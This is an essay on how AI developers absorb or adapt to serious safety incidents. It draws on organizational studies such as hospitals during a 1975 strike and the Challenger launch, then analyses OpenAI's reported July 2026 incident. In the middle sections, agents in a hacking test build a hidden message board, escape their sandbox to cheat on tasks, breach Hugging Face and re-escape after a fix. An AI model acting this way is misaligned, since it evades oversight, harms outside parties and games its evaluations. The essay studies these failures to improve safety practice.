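# How AI developers absorb or adapt to a serious safety incident

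## Absorbing and adapting: the terms and the hospital study behind them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI train large AI models and sell them as chatbots, programming assistants and agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A company whose models are among the most capable in existence is called a frontier developer. Most failures of its models are minor, and engineers fix them as part of ordinary work. A few are serious safety incidents, in which a model causes serious harm, comes close to causing it, or behaves in a way that shows its developer had lost control of it. OpenAI had such an incident in July 2026, when its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

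In the first weeks after an incident, almost any developer will respond, perhaps by stopping a project, moving staff from other work, repairing the system and answering questions from customers and officials. Its behavior six months later is harder to predict. It may be training, testing and releasing models just as it did before, or it may have kept some of the changes it made under pressure, such as a slower release process or less confidence in its own tests. The difference matters because a developer that returns to its old practices brings back the ones that let the failure through, usually when it has a more capable model to manage.

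Serious incidents at AI developers are too few and too recent to show much of a pattern on their own. Organizational researchers have studied a broader version of the question for decades, and much of that work goes back to Alan Meyer's *Adapting to Environmental Jolts* (1982). Meyer studied San Francisco hospitals that lost much of their surgery for a month because doctors went on strike. The article introduced most of the vocabulary and a model of why some organizations return to normal and others do not.

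### What the words mean

Meyer defined jolts as "transient perturbations whose occurrences are difficult to foresee" and that disrupt an organization and may harm it. Britt (1988), in *Analyzing the Shape of Organizational Adaptability in Response to Environmental Jolts*, prefers the word to "crisis", because people use "crisis" for both an outside event and the organization's handling of it, while "jolt" refers only to the event. The most important word in the definition is "transient". After a jolt the surroundings go back to roughly what they were, as when a strike ends, customers return, or reporters move on. A new law that stays in force is not a jolt in this sense, even if it arrives just as suddenly.

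Absorption means getting through a jolt and returning to the earlier way of working, while adaptation means keeping new practices or assumptions after the jolt has passed. Meyer called absorption "resiliency" and adaptation "retention", and "resiliency" has caused some confusion since. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), in *Organizing for Resilience*, note that Meyer meant the ability to take a single shock and restore the previous order. They follow psychologists who study child development and use "resilience" to mean coming out of trouble stronger and more resourceful, so a company that calls itself resilient after an accident could mean either.

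Britt lists four places where Meyer looked for adaptation: the beliefs an organization acts on, its structure, its reserves, and the range of responses it can use. At an AI developer, the equivalents might be a changed view of what its models can do, a safety team with the authority to stop a release, computing power set aside for testing, and a rehearsed shutdown procedure. Organizational researchers call the reserves slack, meaning money, staff time, computing power or goodwill beyond what current operations need.

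The split between absorbing and adapting resembles a distinction in the theory of learning. Argyris (1982), a business theorist, wrote that an organization learns to the extent that it identifies and corrects its errors, and that it therefore also needs some way of knowing when it can't. He divided such learning into two kinds, using a thermostat as his example. A thermostat that turns the heat on and off to keep a room at a set temperature is doing single-loop learning, because it corrects errors without questioning the setting. In double-loop learning, as Belshaw summarizes it in *TB871*, somebody asks whether the setting is right. An account of Argyris's work in the management magazine strategy+business likewise distinguishes refining a process from refining the theories and assumptions underneath it. It adds that the theories a company professes often differ from the ones its people act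 on, and that nothing gets overturned while that gap lasts.

Suppose a model breaks out of the closed environment where engineers are testing it. The engineers close the hole and add a monitor that will raise an alarm if a model tries the same route again. This corrects the error but leaves their assumptions unchanged. If they then ask whether any such environment can contain a model that capable, and change what they test and when because of the answer, they have revised an assumption, which is double-loop learning. Many errors need only the first kind of response. Double-loop learning takes a lot of time and resources, and an organization that reexamined its basic beliefs after every error would get little done.

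Meyer drew on Argyris when he separated resiliency from retention, but his distinction does not always match Argyris's. A developer that adds a step to its release checklist after an incident, and still follows that step two years later, has adapted without revising any belief about its models.

### Thirty days without anesthesiologists

In 1975 an insurer cancelled malpractice cover for doctors in the San Francisco area. This insurance pays the costs when patients sue, and doctors are reluctant to operate without it. On 1 May the anesthesiologists began a strike that lasted 30 days. *Environmental Jolts and Industry Revolutions* (Meyer, Brooks and Goes, 1990) recounts that hospitals lost their elective surgery at once because most surgeons and referring physicians supported the strike. Beds emptied, cash ran down, and observers predicted that some hospitals would soon go bankrupt.

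For a researcher, the strike was close to an experiment. It hit every hospital in the area at the same time, and none of them had caused it or been through anything like it. By luck, Meyer was already collecting data on the strategies and structures of 19 local hospitals for another purpose when it began, so he knew what they had looked like beforehand and did not have to rely on executives' later recollections. Once the strike started, he observed the hospitals from inside, conducted interviews and examined budget records. He measured the damage by the proportional fall in occupancy, full-time-equivalent staff and projected revenue, and recovery by how long a hospital took to return to its earlier number of operations and share of filled beds. Britt reports that, among 17 of the hospitals, those with larger falls took longer to recover.

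Meyer sorted the hospitals with a scheme by Raymond Miles and Charles Snow, two management scholars. In their terms a defender holds on to a narrow, stable market and competes on efficiency. A prospector keeps looking for new services and markets, and an analyzer does some of each. A reactor has no consistent strategy at all. Meyer followed three hospitals at close range, one from each of the stable types. The comparison that Meyer and colleagues published in 1990 leaves out the analyzer and puts a reactor next to a defender and a prospector, which makes the contrast sharper. Before the strike the three looked like this:

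| | Memorial | Community | Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Defender | Prospector | Reactor |
| Structure | By function | By product | By function |
| Guiding image | Lean and hungry | Entrepreneurial mob | Physicians' workshop |
| Shared values | Efficiency, predictability, self-reliance | Innovation, pluralism, professional autonomy | Harmony, paternalism |
| Cash reserves | Large | Small | Small |
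| Staffing | Too few | Too many | Too many |
| Investment in technology | Small | Large | Small |

Memorial's managers decided to wait out the strike. They announced that nobody would lose their job, paid idle staff out of the hospital's reserves and sought the quiet cooperation of its physicians. This left Memorial overstaffed and running at a loss for a month, which was strange for an organization that prided itself on thrift. But Memorial spent little on formal controls and depended on the commitment of its employees, which layoffs would have put at risk. When the doctors came back, Memorial returned to the way it had operated before the strike.

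Community could not have done the same because it had little cash, but it had more staff than it needed and middle managers who were used to running their own units. Its leaders cut staffing, drew up contingency plans and centralized decisions during the strike. The loose, free-spending hospital quickly became tightly coordinated and frugal. Its chief executive later called the strike "a good experiment". Afterwards, Community also returned to its earlier strategy and structure.

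Industry experts thought Pacific was close to bankruptcy even before the strike and expected it to be the first hospital to fail. Its chief executive took advantage of this by warning that collapse was imminent. He used the warning to justify permanently closing half a dozen money-losing programs, breaking labor agreements and laying off many staff, only some of whom he rehired. He said the hospital came out of the strike in far better shape than it went in. The experts afterwards reclassified it as a defender.

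Meyer and colleagues call what Memorial and Community did "adaptation" and what Pacific did "metamorphosis". In the terms defined above, Memorial and Community absorbed the jolt and Pacific adapted. Community is a less clear case because its chief executive thought the hospital had learned something of value, and a hospital can retain a lesson without changing its strategy.

In May 1975, an observer would have had trouble telling which hospital was going to change. Memorial and Community both became something like their own opposites during the strike, then changed back. Drastic measures in the first month were compatible with either lasting change or none. Similarly, a developer that halts projects and reassigns hundreds of engineers in the weeks after an incident may be changing permanently, or it may later go back to how it was, as Community did.

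### From perception to outcome

Meyer's model explains these differences as a sequence. A shock reaches an organization, and its managers have to decide how to interpret it. Because of their strategy, they are used to watching some parts of the world and ignoring others. Their ideology, the shared beliefs about what the organization is for and how its members should behave, shapes what they think the event means. Managers at Memorial saw the strike as a storm, while those at Community saw the same strike as an experiment and those at Pacific saw it as the edge of a cliff.

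The organization then responds according to that reading, within the limits of its slack, or spare resources. Memorial could keep idle staff on the payroll because it had money in the bank, and Community could shed staff because it had more than it needed. Structure affects who makes decisions and how fast they travel. After the shock passes, the organization either restores its old arrangements or keeps the new ones. Absorbing a shock tends to use up slack, while adapting may leave an organization with more than it had before, as at Pacific, where the cuts were permanent.

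When Meyer compared the parts of the model across the hospitals, ideology and strategy predicted responses better than structure or slack did. The table above points the same way. Community and Pacific had the same small reserves and the same surplus of staff, yet only Community went back to its old strategy. Memorial and Pacific had the same structure but also responded differently. Unlike the other two hospitals, Pacific had no strategy that anybody was attached to. The simplest reason it didn't return to its old strategy may be that it had nothing coherent to return to.

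Ranking the four factors is complicated because they are not independent. Memorial was rich in cash because it had been a thrifty defender for years, and Community's surplus staff and equipment came from its strategy as a prospector. If strategy determines what kind of slack a hospital accumulates, a statistical comparison will attribute some of slack's effect to strategy. Ideology and structure are related too. In a companion paper on the same 19 hospitals, *How Ideologies Supplant Formal Structures And Shape Responses To Environments*, Meyer (1982) found that harmonious ideologies went with simple structures and discordant ones with elaborate structures. Slack may also have no single effect to estimate, since a recent study of hospital staffing, *Cut them some slack*, found that the same type of reserve had different effects under different outside conditions.

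The sample was also small. With 19 hospitals, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.78. That is enough to conclude that ideology probably matters, but not to be very confident that it matters more than cash. Meyer's close observation of individual hospitals is better evidence for the ranking than the statistics are, because he could see managers with similar means choosing different responses. For AI developers, who are fewer still, the ranking is best treated as a hypothesis about where to look first.

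Meyer's other main finding was that executives used the strike to push through changes that had little to do with it. Pacific's chief executive said that the strike "provided the leverage we needed to cut costs", but the unprofitable programs had been losing money before it began. This makes adaptation after a jolt harder to interpret. A developer that reorganizes its research teams two months after an incident may keep the change for years, but it may have planned the change before the incident. A change counts as learning from the incident only if it has some connection with what went wrong.

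Other organizational theorists would have expected less variety. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in 1981 that threat makes organizations rigid: decision makers take in less information, control moves to the top, and people fall back on what they already know. Sutcliffe and Vogus object that later writers have treated this as inevitable, and the hospital study partly supports their objection. Community's leaders did centralize control, as the theory predicts, but only temporarily. They continued to draw on the autonomy and expertise of the units below them, and they later described the month as a chance to learn. Rigidity under threat seems to be a tendency that some organizations can resist.

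### Recovering to what level?

Britt found a flaw in Meyer's definitions of the two outcomes. Giving quick recovery one name and lasting change another made them look like alternatives, but an organization might well recover quickly and also come out with a different structure and different beliefs, as Community may have done. Evidence, rather than the definitions, should settle whether an organization does both.

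Britt proposed dropping the either/or and tracing performance over time, using three levels and three durations. The levels are how well the organization was performing when the jolt came, how far its performance fell, and where it settled afterwards. The durations are how long the organization held out before performance dropped, how long it took to recover, and how long any improvement lasted. He tried this on airport passenger screening in the United States, treating each wave of hijacking attempts as a jolt and measuring performance by the share of attempts that screeners stopped before the hijacker reached the aircraft.

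In 1975, they stopped 85 percent of 41 attempts. The rate held at 83 percent in 1976, when there were only 12 attempts, then dropped to 29 percent in 1977. A second wave in 1980 brought 31 attempts. Screening improved after a delay, to 53 percent in 1981, but was back at 28 percent by 1983. Anyone looking only at recovery would have judged the system a success in 1980, because its performance never fell below its earlier level of about a third. The annual numbers are small (the 17 percent recorded for 1984 is one attempt out of six), so the drop after 1976 is more trustworthy than the later changes. Even so, the example shows a weakness in the idea of absorption, which is that an organization that was doing badly before a shock can easily return to normal.

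The load on the system was also growing. Screeners handled 202 million passengers in 1975 and 1.1 billion in 1986, and in most cases the contractors who employed them could offer only the minimum wage. Britt suspected that overwork and low pay drove experienced screeners out. Each time the system went back to its old way of working, the same methods had to handle a heavier load.

He also thought that when a response works somewhat, for a while, managers conclude that their existing assumptions are sound and never get round to double-loop learning. According to earlier research on bureaucracies in disasters, which Britt cites, officials first try the responses they already have. If those fail, or look certain to, they change procedures or structures, and they consider more profound changes only if this proves inadequate. On that account, a partly effective fix can do more to prevent adaptation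 than a useless one, because officials stop before they reach the deeper changes.

### A shock of the organization's own making

The hospitals had not caused the strike, and this difference from an AI developer affects nearly everything else. An insurer and the doctors caused it, and when the dispute ended, so did the hospitals' troubles, whether or not the hospitals had changed anything. Nothing in the way Memorial treated its patients in April had produced the events of May, so going back to the way it worked in April was a success.

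A developer whose model does serious harm is in a different position from an organization hit by an outside shock. The cause lies at least partly in how the company trained, tested or supervised the model, and it remains even if public attention fades. Absorption can still be the right response if the failure was a fluke and the repair is complete. But a return to normal needs more justification than it would after an outside shock, because it implies that the company's normal practice was sound, despite some evidence that it wasn't.

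Fault also changes what people are willing to find out. Hospital executives could talk freely about a strike because it didn't reflect badly on anyone in the building. Engineers and managers who investigate their own company's failure may find their own mistakes, a colleague's, or facts that would help a plaintiff's lawyer. Meyer's model begins with perception, which he studied where people had little to hide. Strategy and ideology probably filter perception more when people could be blamed for the event, though his hospital study can't confirm this.

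The strike also differed from an AI incident in how many organizations it affected. It hit every hospital on the same day, so none could lose patients to a rival that was running normally. A model failure usually affects one developer while the others carry on. Memorial's choice to accept a month of losses would have been harder if a competitor across town had been performing surgery throughout.

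The three hospitals in the table also all survived the jolt, and Meyer and colleagues describe their different responses as effective. Because none of the hospitals failed, the comparison can show how organizations respond to a jolt, but it provides much less evidence about which responses are dangerous.

### When the surroundings do not come back

Meyer himself put the model to its most serious test in July 1987, when he began a new study of hospitals in the same region with Geoffrey Brooks and James Goes. They planned to follow 30 hospitals, interview the chief executives every six months, and relate each hospital's response to its later performance. In the six weeks before the first interviews, two of the hospitals merged, other organizations acquired three, and seven got new chief executives. Meyer and colleagues concluded that their framework, which rested on the 1982 study, could not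 account for what they were seeing. It treated a response to change as an attempt to regain balance with the surroundings, but they wrote that in the middle of an upheaval "there is no equilibrium to be sought".

This change built more slowly than the strike and was much larger. In 1982 and 1983 the state and federal governments changed how they paid hospitals, made them bid for contracts to treat poor patients, and removed a barrier to new competitors. Each step looked fairly harmless, but together they released pressures that had been growing for years from overbuilding, new medical technology and new kinds of health insurance. One kind, the preferred provider plan, steers patients to hospitals that have agreed to a discount. Its enrollment in California grew from under 300,000 in 1983 to over 12 million in 1987. Some hospitals signed contracts with as many as 90 insurance plans at once,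 often at discounts of more than 30 percent, without reliable figures for what their own services cost. Executives said they felt confused and impotent, and many admitted they had lost all but tactical control of their organizations.

The study ran until 1991, and in 2005 Meyer looked back on the whole series with Vibha Gaba and Kenneth Colwell in an article on organizations far from equilibrium. They distinguish three forms of sudden change. In a jolt, conditions depart from their old level and then return to it; in a step, they move to a new level and stay there; in an oscillation, they swing back and forth without settling. The 1982 model is a theory of jolts, and it is misleading when applied to the other two forms. If the doctors had never gone back to work, Memorial's plan to pay everyone out of savings would have ended in bankruptcy, and observers would remember it as denial. After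 a step, the organization that holds out longest may still run out of money, only later than the others. In an oscillation, an organization that keeps the changes it made during the latest swing may be equipped for conditions that have already passed.

Lasting breaks can also make change more worthwhile. In *Organizational Environments in Flux*, a later study of hospitals and savings and loan associations, Haveman, Russo and Meyer (2001) argue that abrupt regulatory change disables an organization's routine responses, which makes a change to its core more likely to benefit it. By that reasoning, a developer might be right to avoid deep change in calm years but wrong to keep avoiding it when the rules are shifting.

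An AI incident seldom fits only one form. Public anger after it is probably a jolt, since coverage fades within weeks or months. Political pressure for new rules may oscillate, rising after each failure and sinking before the next. What the incident reveals about the technology is usually a step. A model's ability to break into another company's computers remains after the coverage ends, and the next model is likely to be better at it. A developer can therefore absorb the anger and the questions, which are the part of the event it sees most, and wrongly conclude when they subside that its surroundings have recovered.

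It is also hard to tell the forms apart at the time. The executives whom Meyer and colleagues interviewed were upbeat in July 1987 and somber six months later. By the summer of 1988 they were cutting their losses and hoping to hold out until conditions improved, as one would in a jolt. They did not generally accept that the changes were permanent until January 1989, a year and a half after the first interviews and about six years after the governments had acted. An AI developer that took as long to reach that conclusion would have released several generations of models by then.

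## How a developer notices a failure and decides what it was

Meyer's model begins with managers interpreting a shock they already know about, such as the May 1975 strike, which nobody at a San Francisco hospital could have missed. An AI developer may not know that an incident has happened. A model's misbehavior may show up only as a few odd log entries, and the harm may occur on another company's computers. Before anybody can interpret the event, somebody has to notice a signal and pass it to a person with the authority to act.

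That person then has to decide what kind of event it is, which largely determines the response. Suppose AI agents overload an internal software service until it stops working. If staff call this an outage, the engineers who run the service restart it and go back to other work. If they call it a security breach, the security team finds the way in, blocks it and replaces the exposed passwords. If they call it the work of a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals or uses methods its developer did not intend, researchers have to ask what the model learned in training, whether it will try another route, and whether it should be running. All three descriptions can be true of the same event, but staff will send it to different people depending on which one they choose, and the engineers who restart the service may have no authority to stop a training run.

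### The Challenger launch

The right people can receive a warning sign many times and still misclassify it. The standard example comes from sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of a booster rocket had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape.

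In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan traced how NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had dealt with the boosters' O-ring seals since 1981. The design allowed for no erosion of the O-rings. When a ring came back slightly burned from an early flight, engineers studied the damage, decided there was enough margin and approved the next flight, which landed safely. Later flights caused worse damage, and each time the engineers documented and analyzed it and concluded that it was within what they now considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gradual drift in which a practice that violates safety norms comes to seem normal because people have repeated it without disaster.

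In Vaughan's account, managers followed NASA's review procedures and sincerely believed the shuttle was safe to fly. She rejected the view that they had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. The warning signs were also easy to discount, because several clean flights might follow a bad one and damage that turned up often enough became routine.

The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA to wait. The forecast was below freezing, and on the coldest earlier flight the booster seals had been at 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion. Barkett and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the burden of proof, in which engineers who had once needed to show that a flight was safe now had to show that it was unsafe.

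Before the Challenger launch, engineers could not show that cold made seal damage more likely, partly because they compared only the flights with damaged seals, some of which had taken place in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights, using figures NASA already had before the launch. Seals were damaged on three of the 20 launches at 66°F (19°C) or above and on all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below. If temperature had made no difference, a split that extreme would occur less than once in 200 times.

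The shuttle's record was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked. All 24 earlier missions had returned, but even with a one in ten chance of losing the shuttle on each mission, 24 safe returns in a row would happen about 8 percent of the time.

### Why lucky escapes reassure people

The flights that came back with burned seals were near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but, partly by luck, did not. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people interpret such events in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, business students, NASA staff and space contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped a peer review for lack of time and had not investigated a possible design flaw in a spacecraft. One group read that the mission succeeded, another that the flaw caused a problem but the craft survived because it happened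 to be well aligned with the sun, and a third that the craft was lost. People who read about the lucky escape rated the manager about as highly as those who read about the clean success, although the manager had made the same decisions in every version.

Another experiment put participants in charge of a Mars rover with a dust storm approaching. They could drive on and risk wrecking the rover, or stop and wait. All participants were told the same probability of damage, but 75 percent of those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of those without that information. The earlier escapes seem to have made the same probability feel less dangerous.

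Learning from survival can be reasonable, because an undamaged rover is some evidence that the estimated risk was too high. But the evidence is usually weak. If the chance of failure in each storm is 40 percent, a rover will still get through three storms in a row about 22 percent of the time. Someone who sees that happen should become a little less worried, but the jump from 13 to 75 percent looks like a much larger change.

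These were hypothetical decisions by individuals with nothing at stake, so they can't establish how a company would behave. Evidence from airlines makes the pattern more credible. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) examined US carriers from 1990 to 2007 and found that they improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of danger. Similarly, in experiments on hurricane damage by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012), people took fewer precautions when they thought of an event as a disaster that did not happen, and more when they thought of it as one that almost did. A developer's staff can describe the same near miss in either of these ways.

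In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz examined how organizations can learn from events that rarely happen. An airline, for example, cannot wait for enough crashes to calculate a trend. They suggested that organizations could learn more by examining many aspects of each event, gathering several interpretations of it, and treating near misses as part of their experience. They also noted that near misses are hard to interpret, because a narrowly avoided collision is evidence both that the danger is real and that the system for avoiding it works. They added that a group that studies one event closely may agree on an account of it that is wrong.

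Small escapes in testing are some of the best evidence an AI developer will get before a serious incident. OpenAI had several in May, June and early July 2026.

### OpenAI from May to July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in environments that were supposed to have no internet access. Agents running on the models found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them cheat on the test. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risks, later counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the improvised message board (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

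The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report OpenAI published the same day in August.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board |
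| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test who were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–7 July | An internal software service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | The security team blocked the known route and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
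| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity by accounts on OpenAI's network | Responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched ones from Hugging Face's own investigation | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

Somebody saw the problem in late May, but the information did not reach the people who needed it six weeks later. OpenAI has not explained what the team did with it. The June alert is harder to blame on poor communication alone, because the responders had most of the relevant facts and judged them tolerable. They had identified the message board and knew that agents were using it to move around the network.

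OpenAI has not said why. One plausible reason is that this was a hacking test, and when a model's task is to hack, an alert about its hacking can look like a sign that the test is working. Staff may also have been used to such incidents. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, and that staff always tried to patch the holes. This resembles the routine signals that Vaughan described at NASA, although the evidence is one anonymous comment.

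The July outage shows most clearly how the classification of a failure shapes its repair. OpenAI opened a security incident, and the security team competently took the damaged service offline, removed the exposed credentials and closed the route the agents had used. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect, since the leaders in charge did not know what it was. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found a new way onto the internet and set up another message board.

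The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the first board and reach the internet. Rebuilding the service did not change what the model had learned. When OpenAI's researchers later studied the behavior, they found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around the limits of their environment. They also found that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. A security team looking for the way in would have had little reason to check either the training rewards or which tasks the agents discussed.

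The next opportunity came on 16 July, when Hugging Face said that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the intrusion but that it did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI treated this as a breach at a supplier. Nobody connected the announcement with agents that had escaped OpenAI's own controls earlier that month. That is strange in hindsight, but at the time it would have been reasonable to guess that criminals were using another company's model, and the leaders of the July response may not have known how far the escaped agents had got.

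OpenAI finally received an alert on 19 July, about a week after the worst of the break-in at Hugging Face. The alert concerned a different attack, in which the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. If they had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face's investigators, who had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in their evidence.

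More monitoring would have helped. OpenAI says the automated system it now uses to read models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior. Staff would also still have to decide that an alert was a reason to stop, and when one went off on 27 June, they decided to let the test run.

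OpenAI's two August accounts differ slightly on how serious that failure was. According to the shorter one, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report uses "could have".

### Security incident or misaligned model?

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July, it filed the announcement under "Security" and called the event a "security incident during model evaluation". Three days later, Booth reported that observers were calling it the first real case of an AI developer losing control of its models. By late August, OpenAI was drawing separate lessons for security and for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had "initially understood the Hugging Face incident primarily as a security issue",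 and now attributed the intrusion to models that had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

The new label changed what OpenAI looked for. A review of its models' past activity turned up cases of agents posting material on other people's websites. OpenAI named this "agent spam", and it falls outside the usual security categories. By late September the company had notified dozens of outside parties about various kinds of misaligned activity, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). A review limited to break-ins would probably have missed some of these cases.

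Some security specialists think the first label was closer to the truth. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the event a failure of security operations. OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another but let them all reach a shared, network-connected service, a type of design error that security engineers have known about for decades. Jake Williams, an expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), puts more weight on what happened after the outage. He calls it "nothing short of negligence" that the security team knew agents were exploiting the service and still did not add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt.

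Both criticisms seem right but incomplete. Stronger containment might well have stopped this attack, and Williams's point holds whatever the event is called. But the security label doesn't explain why the models attacked the containment. A developer that accepts only that label will improve its containment while its models keep trying to get out. OpenAI has some evidence that models can become less likely to attack even when the containment stays the same. In a test it built after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

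The choice of label also affects who gets blamed. Describing a failure as a security incident rather than misalignment can make it sound like bad luck with somebody else's faulty software instead of a problem with the developer's own training methods. A company therefore has a reason to prefer the security label, though nothing OpenAI has published indicates that it chose its first description for that reason, and it later corrected the description in public.

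The simplest explanation may be that OpenAI had no suitable category ready for the event. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that agents' behavior does not always fit the traditional types of safety or security incident. IANS recommends that companies decide in advance which kinds of unexpected agent behavior count as an incident and what staff must do when they see one. The on-call staff on 27 June would then have had a rule to apply instead of judging a new kind of event during a test.

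### How much does drift explain?

Barkett and colleagues expect failures like these from AI developers. They compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and find four mechanisms at work before the disasters. Pressure to produce made safety work look like an obstacle, and past success gave false assurance. The division of labor kept warnings from the people who could act on them, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. Finally, outside overseers grew too close to the organizations they oversaw. Barkett and colleagues argue that all four are now present at frontier developers, which are also younger than NASA or Boeing were and work with systems that are harder to inspect.

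One objection is that these cases were chosen because they ended in disaster. Organizations that drift for decades without an accident are rarely studied. To know whether drift predicts disaster, one also needs to know how common it is among organizations that never have one. Suppose 1 percent of organizations in an industry suffer a disaster, and 90 percent of those had drifted beforehand. If 80 percent of the others had also drifted, finding drift at an organization would raise its estimated chance of disaster only from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. If only 10 percent of the others had drifted, the estimate would rise to about 8 percent.

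Barkett and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their cases establish how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure", and that their observations of AI developers also fit organizations learning under difficult conditions. They cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in every industry it covered, including oil and gas, aviation, health care and rail. They take this as evidence that drift is built into organizations that manage risk under competitive pressure. The finding also strengthens the objection, because if drift is that widespread, its presence is a poor guide to which organization will fail.

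Their argument is more useful as a description of how warnings get lost. Staff had seen the message board in May and June, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it, which is close to a textbook example of structural secrecy. The evidence for normalization in Vaughan's strict sense is weaker. NASA had a written standard that allowed no erosion, and relaxed it through formal reviews over several years. The episode at OpenAI took about six weeks, and the company does not seem to have had a clear rule about agents passing messages to one another that staff could relax.

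The incident also has the same selection problem as the older disasters, since OpenAI searched its May and June records so carefully only because of what happened in July. Other developers found similar events once they had a reason to look. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. A fair test of the drift theory would need the alerts that staff at all these companies dismissed, including the ones that were not followed by an incident.

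## What OpenAI did after the July 2026 incident

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton theorized that threat makes organizations rigid. Under threat, decision makers take in less information because they concentrate on whatever seems most urgent, consult fewer people and rely on what they already believe. Authority moves to the top and procedures become more formal. With less information and fewer people involved, the organization falls back on the responses it has practiced most. In their view, this rigidity is not always harmful. A practiced response may be the best one if the threat is familiar, and it does damage mainly when conditions have changed and it no longer fits.

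For an AI developer, threat rigidity predicts that a few executives and lawyers will take over after an incident and tell outsiders little. They will handle it as the kind of emergency the company has rehearsed, usually a security breach. An older theory, from Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), predicts nearly the opposite, that organizations search for new solutions when results fall short of their goals. They search first near the symptom and what they already do, and go further only if that fails. A developer whose test environment let a model escape would start with that environment, then might move on to its monitoring and training methods, and perhaps eventually to its plans for more capable models.

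OpenAI's behavior best fits the first prediction in the days after it discovered the attack, and the second in the weeks that followed. Some of its actions later in the year are harder to match to either prediction because the people involved disagree about what happened.

### The first ten days

Most of OpenAI's first measures were standard security work, but they were far more drastic than its response to the outage in early July, when tests resumed after two days. On 20 July, according to its technical report, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents had been taking. It also cut off the research environment's outbound network access and removed the software service that the agents had exploited. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of experimental models behind the attack and locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.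 Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

Control moved toward senior leaders, as threat rigidity predicts. Teams reported regularly to executives, and outside lawyers played a large part. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings as an expert assisting those lawyers. Companies often choose this arrangement because it can keep an investigator's findings confidential if somebody sues.

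OpenAI was also slow to answer questions in public. On 23 July, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions about the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date for it.

On the day OpenAI connected its models to the attack, it told Hugging Face of their probable role, and it told the public a day later. In an update on 28 July, it said the models had also used exposed credentials during the attack to get into four accounts on four other services. A company becoming more secretive would probably not have volunteered this within a week. On 29 July, OpenAI also agreed to let outside researchers examine what the models had done.

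### The outside review

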